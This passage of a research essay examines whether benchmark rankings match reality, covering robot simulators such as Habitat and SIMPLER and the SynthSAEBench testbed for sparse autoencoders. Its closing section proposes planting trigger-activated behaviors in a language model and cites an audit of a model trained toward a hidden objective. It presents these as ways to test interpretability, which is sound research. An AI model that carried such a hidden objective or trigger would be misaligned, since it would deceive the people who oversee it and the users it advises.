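Even these variants come from the same program. Tobin and colleagues' detector had an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, about a third or less of its error on real ones. They point out that held-out simulated data can't reveal this kind of overfitting. Similarly, testing on held-out variants can't reveal that a ranking depends on something all the variants share, such as the rule that an activation is a sum of feature directions.

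Researchers can adapt the optimality gap to check whether 20 tuning variants are enough. They would draw 20 more, run the same ten settings on them, and measure how much the best setting on these new variants beats the one they had already chosen. If the difference is larger than the leads they want to report, they need more tuning variants. For one architecture, this takes 200 runs, or about 58 GPU-hours. The best of ten fixed settings on the new variants is easy to find, so the check avoids the problem of poor reference policies.

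If researchers change a method after seeing its results on the test variants, they have used those variants for tuning, and they need new ones to test the next version.

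## Checking simulated rankings against real systems

A ranking can hold on every variant of a simulator and still be wrong, because all the variants may share a false assumption. Suppose method B is really 0.05 better than method A, but the shared assumption adds 0.10 to A's score on every variant. A then leads by an average of 0.05 in simulation. If that lead has a standard deviation of 0.02 across variants, A wins on more than 99% of variants. Testing more variants makes the estimate of the average lead more precise but doesn't remove the 0.10 error.

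Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced a flaw of this kind in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. After the robot has put a can in a basket, the physics engine sometimes calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, although the two don't touch. The engine removes the false overlap in one step, which throws the can out, and the benchmark records a failure. In a test without a robot, the can started from 300 resting positions close to one where this had happened, and it flew out from 91% of them. Either making the can ten times as heavy or using more solver iterations only lowered this to 90%, so someone who varied only these two factors would have found very stable results.

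Researchers can check a simulated ranking by running the same methods on real systems and seeing whether the order agrees. This check is imprecise in causal discovery and gene-network inference because the reference graphs for CausalArena's real tables and BEELINE's experimental data contain errors. It is more reliable in robotics, where anyone can see whether a robot reached its goal.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

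Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran the same nine navigation agents in the Habitat simulator and on a wheeled robot. Each agent received camera images plus the distance and direction to a goal, and had to stop within 20 cm of it. The team set up cardboard obstacles in a room in three arrangements and made a 3D scan of each for the simulator. Each agent made five trips in each arrangement and repeated them three times, both in simulation and on the robot, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours.

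The agents shared one design. Each paired one of three kinds of input (a depth camera, a color camera, or depth estimated from color images) with one of three training set-ups, which differed in simulated motor noise and in how the simulator handled collisions.

Kadian and colleagues first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between simulated and real success rates. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the real robot varied widely. Habitat let simulated robots slide along walls they hit, and agents had learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stops on contact.

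The team then tried 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of motor noise. The best had sliding off and no noise. The challenge settings also had no noise, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the robot, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with the robot, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
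| Kendall's tau, from those pairs | 0.50 | 0.72 |

SPL is the success rate weighted by path length, so an agent gets less credit for a detour. The same agent had the highest SPL on the robot and under both simulator settings. Its lead in simulation was only 0.01 under the challenge settings, which allowed sliding, and 0.06 without sliding.

Turning off sliding didn't make every score accurate. The SPL of one agent trained with sliding fell from 0.80 to 0.44, below the 0.58 it scored on the robot. The SPL of an agent trained without sliding also fell, from 0.69 to 0.42, close to its score of 0.44 on the robot. So sliding in the test simulator could raise an agent's score even if the agent had trained without it.

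The correlation of 0.844 is imprecise because it comes from only nine agents. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97. The team also chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine agents in the same room, so a new set of agents would be a fairer test. Still, the correlation isn't the only evidence for the explanation, because the robot plainly can't slide.

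Comparing several navigation simulators might not have exposed the problem, because sliding was also on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab and was common elsewhere. Simulators allow sliding partly because it makes a simulated body easier for people to steer.

A less realistic simulator can be more useful. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong et al., 2022) compares ways of training legged robots to navigate. Policies trained with a simple model of the robot's motion transferred better than policies trained with detailed physics. The detailed simulation was slow, so the policies got less practice, and they also overfitted to its inaccuracies. Speed matters less for a benchmark, which needs far fewer runs than training does, but inaccuracy is still a concern because each added detail may be modeled incorrectly.

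### SIMPLER and the size of a ranking mistake

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a simulator, SIMPLER, to test policies trained on real robots. To make its images more like the ones the policies were trained on, they pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the robot. They compared the simulated results with real tests over about 1,500 episodes.

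They also proposed a measure that weights each ranking mistake by the difference between the two policies' scores on the real robot. Let Rᵢ be policy i's real score. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the rank violation is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Otherwise it is zero. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average of each policy's largest violation, so 0 is best. Here is the calculation for picking up a Coke can.

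| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in SIMPLER | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 0.920 | 0.710 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.054 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.067 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0 |

SIMPLER reversed the real order of the three best policies, and Kendall's tau is only 0.6. The MMRV still looks excellent, at (0.067 + 0.054 + 0.067)/6 = 0.031, because the real gaps among those three are small. With 75 robot trials per policy, the largest of these gaps is about 1.3 standard errors, so the real order may itself be partly luck.

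Both MMRV and ordinary correlation can mislead. If every policy scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the robot, MMRV couldn't exceed 0.05 even if the simulator reversed the entire ranking. The correlation for the six policies above is 0.976, but it drops to 0.62 without the two weakest. Most of the agreement comes from telling good policies from bad ones, which is easier than choosing among good ones.

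Li, Hsu and colleagues then varied the can's mass and the gripper's friction in 16 combinations, and the MMRV was 0.031 in each. In simulation, the fully trained RT-1 almost certainly still ranked above two policies that had beaten it on the robot, so the stable order was no evidence that the order was right. The team also got good agreement in a second simulator, Isaac Sim, but both simulators use the same physics engine, PhysX, in which Zhou and colleagues later found the false overlaps.

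Two of their other results bear on how to design variants. First, they tried averaging over scenes with random lighting, backgrounds, table textures and clutter, much as in domain randomization. Over three tasks this gave a mean MMRV of 0.143, worse than the 0.056 for the one scene matched to reality. Some policies cope worse than others with strange images, so averaging over strange scenes penalized them for something the real test didn't involve. Second, matching only part of the scene could make the rankings less accurate than matching none of it. On the drawer tasks, with three policies, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching, but 0.142 when the team matched the background and drawer but not the robot's colors.

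### Robot simulators tested in 2025 and 2026

Newer policies have been harder to rank with SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five recent policies, which turn images and written instructions into robot actions, in three simulators and in 1,115 trials on a real arm across nine tasks. It ranks the policies separately under changes to the camera image, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction and the object itself. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the simulated and real rankings.

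| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Mean | Mean MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

A random order of five policies would reach 0.70 or more 12% of the time, so no single column is strong evidence about REALM. VLA-Arena's values range from 0 to 1 depending on what the test changes. The study also swapped one object in REALM for five others, which changed the success rates but not the order of the policies. This is another case of a ranking that was stable inside an imperfect simulator.

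Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's mean correlation to 0.875. A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar, and a little fine-tuning removes this handicap. Too much fine-tuning hides real differences between policies because they then fit the simulator.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same rise and fall in *PolaRiS*. They turn short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. They fine-tuned four policies on other simulated rooms before testing them. Over six paired environments, the ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, with a minimum of 0.81. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the robot ranged from good to poor. As with the sliding agents, the simulated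 scores were too high and too close together to rank the policies.

Some simulators are neural networks that generate video of what the robot would see next. Jain and colleagues found that an open one, Ctrl-World, often generated false events when the robot touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.22. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a newer simulator and reports that its rankings of eight policies had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. Agreement improved as the number of simulated trials grew. The two studies used different tests, so the difference in results doesn't measure progress exactly, but the second result shows that a learned simulator can rank policies well.

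Fixing a single error can matter as much as building a better simulator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the threshold that caused the false overlaps, the Spearman correlation with a real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97 across five models. Both figures are rough because they had only 30 robot trials per model. The error could change the ranking because it didn't affect all models equally. On five tasks with containers, 40 of the 44 failures of the model LingBot-VA involved a thrown object, compared with 6 of 10 for HyVLA. HyVLA led 90.0% to 83.1% on the official score, but LingBot-VA led 98.0% to 95.6% when the affected episodes were excluded. Neither gap is clearly larger than noise, but reporting only the official score would have hidden that the error might have changed the ranking.

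Results from RoboDojo, which has both a simulated and a real-robot test, are less encouraging. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) gives scores for nine models on both. Computed from these scores, the Spearman correlation between the two tests is 0.58 for success rates and 0.18 for how far the models got before stopping. π0.5 ranks first in both, but InternVLA-A1 ties for seventh in simulation and ranks second on the robot. However, the simulated and real scenes aren't matched, and the real tasks were so hard that the second-place model succeeded in 8 of 170 trials and the sixth-place model in 3.

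Such small counts are a general problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites an example in which two policies get 20 trials each and their success rates differ by 18 percentage points. The chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better is still above one in ten. According to the survey, showing that one simulator tracks reality better than another takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) had the same problem when it tested whether using only conditions that a reference policy can solve makes SIMPLER's ranking of five policies more accurate. Tau between the simulated and real rankings was 0.60 with or without this restriction. The MMRV fell from 0.064 to 0.056 with it, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to +0.10, so the restriction could have helped or hurt.

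Together, these studies support checking a simulator again whenever the methods change. SIMPLER agreed well with real systems in 2024 on policies that differed greatly in quality, but that agreement didn't carry over to the stronger, more similar policies of 2026.

### Does SynthSAEBench match language models?

Interpretability researchers can't run the robot test, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a substitute. They list five patterns that researchers had already seen in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models, and that appear on SynthSAEBench too:

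1. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but have poor latents.
3. SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes do.
4. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The matches between results on SynthSAEBench and results on real language models are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that performance on the benchmark transfers to SAEs on real models. A match is evidence that a testbed is realistic only if an unrealistic testbed would probably have failed to produce it, and several of these patterns should appear on almost any data. Supervised probes should outperform SAEs because they learn from labels that SAEs never see. A latent that fires more often will catch more true cases and produce more false positives. How well Matching Pursuit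 and Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct also follows largely from their designs.

The remaining match with the language-model results is the order of four architectures by the quality of their latents, with Matryoshka first, Matching Pursuit last, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU in between. A random order would match this 8% of the time (2 of 24 possible orders). The near tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU adds a little evidence, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data, which may have helped produce it. They also knew the language-model results when they chose which patterns to report. The match therefore seems to be some evidence for the testbed, but not strong evidence.

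The matches are even weaker evidence about the testbed's settings. The main order held in most of the sweeps described earlier, so a model with 256 dimensions fits the language-model results about as well as one with 1,536. The order also changes under some ways of training and scoring. Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last on the same testbed, and the first pattern would not have held with their results.

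The language-model side of the comparison is also uncertain. There, "best latents" means the best scores on SAEBench, and Chanin's audit found many SAEBench metrics too noisy to separate similar SAEs. The testbed and SAEBench could also share a bias, since both often score one latent at a time.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also make an argument that doesn't depend on the matches. They call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, meaning that an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where features are probably messier. This answers people who blame SAE failures on features that aren't single directions, since SAEs struggle on the benchmark even without such features. The argument works for architectures that assume single-direction features, but not for one like SpaDE, which expects concepts to form clusters and could do well on a model that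 has them despite doing badly on SynthSAEBench.

Predictions made in advance would be a much stronger test. Researchers could rank ten architectures or design changes on the testbed, publish the ranking, and then train all ten on a language model. If the testbed had no predictive value, tau between the two rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value above 0.5 would be hard to attribute to chance. With five seeds each, this requires 50 SAEs per language model. The ten should include several that perform similarly on real models, because SIMPLER's results show that a few weak entries can easily inflate agreement.

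### What researchers can check on a real language model

Three kinds of check remain, and each settles something different.

Proxy metrics, such as reconstruction error or the scores in SAEBench, can be computed without knowing the true features. If the gap between two SAEs' scores exceeds the noise, these metrics can show which SAE is better at a particular job, such as detecting a known concept with a few latents. That is enough for someone who wants an SAE for that job. But the metrics can't show which SAE recovered more of the model's features, as Matching Pursuit's results on SynthSAEBench demonstrate.

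A supervised probe can show that a concept is present in the activations. If a probe detects French text almost perfectly and no small group of latents does, the SAE has failed to isolate information that was there. Repeating this over a hundred concepts ranks SAEs by something closer to ground truth than reconstruction. The ranking covers only concepts that people thought to label, and a probe may have learned a cue that usually accompanies the concept. The model also may not use the information the probe detects.

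Researchers can first try this check on a testbed, where the true features are known. They would train probes on the planted features, rank the SAEs by how well their latents agree with the probes, and compare that ranking with the ranking by MCC. If the two rankings disagree on the testbed, researchers have little reason to trust the probe-based ranking on a language model.

The last option is to fine-tune a real language model to show a chosen behavior, such as giving bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, and test whether a method can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs. This is good evidence that such an investigation can work, but it doesn't show whether one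 SAE architecture is better than another, because the teams also had other tools and there was only one objective to find.

A ranking would need many planted behaviors. Suppose one architecture exposes 20 of 30 behaviors and another exposes 14. If we treat these as separate samples, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, while the same rates on 60 behaviors would give 2.3. Evaluators should also hide the architecture's identity from the people or programs that search the latents, because expectations about the architecture could determine the result.

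Planted behaviors are tested inside a real model, which includes features nobody has thought to simulate. If an architecture leads on every variant of SynthSAEBench but finds fewer planted behaviors than other architectures, its lead probably doesn't carry over to finding behaviors in real models. If it finds more, that is weaker evidence that its lead does carry over, because fine-tuning may leave a cleaner and more conspicuous trace than ordinary training does. A method could then find planted behaviors well but miss those the model learned in ordinary training.
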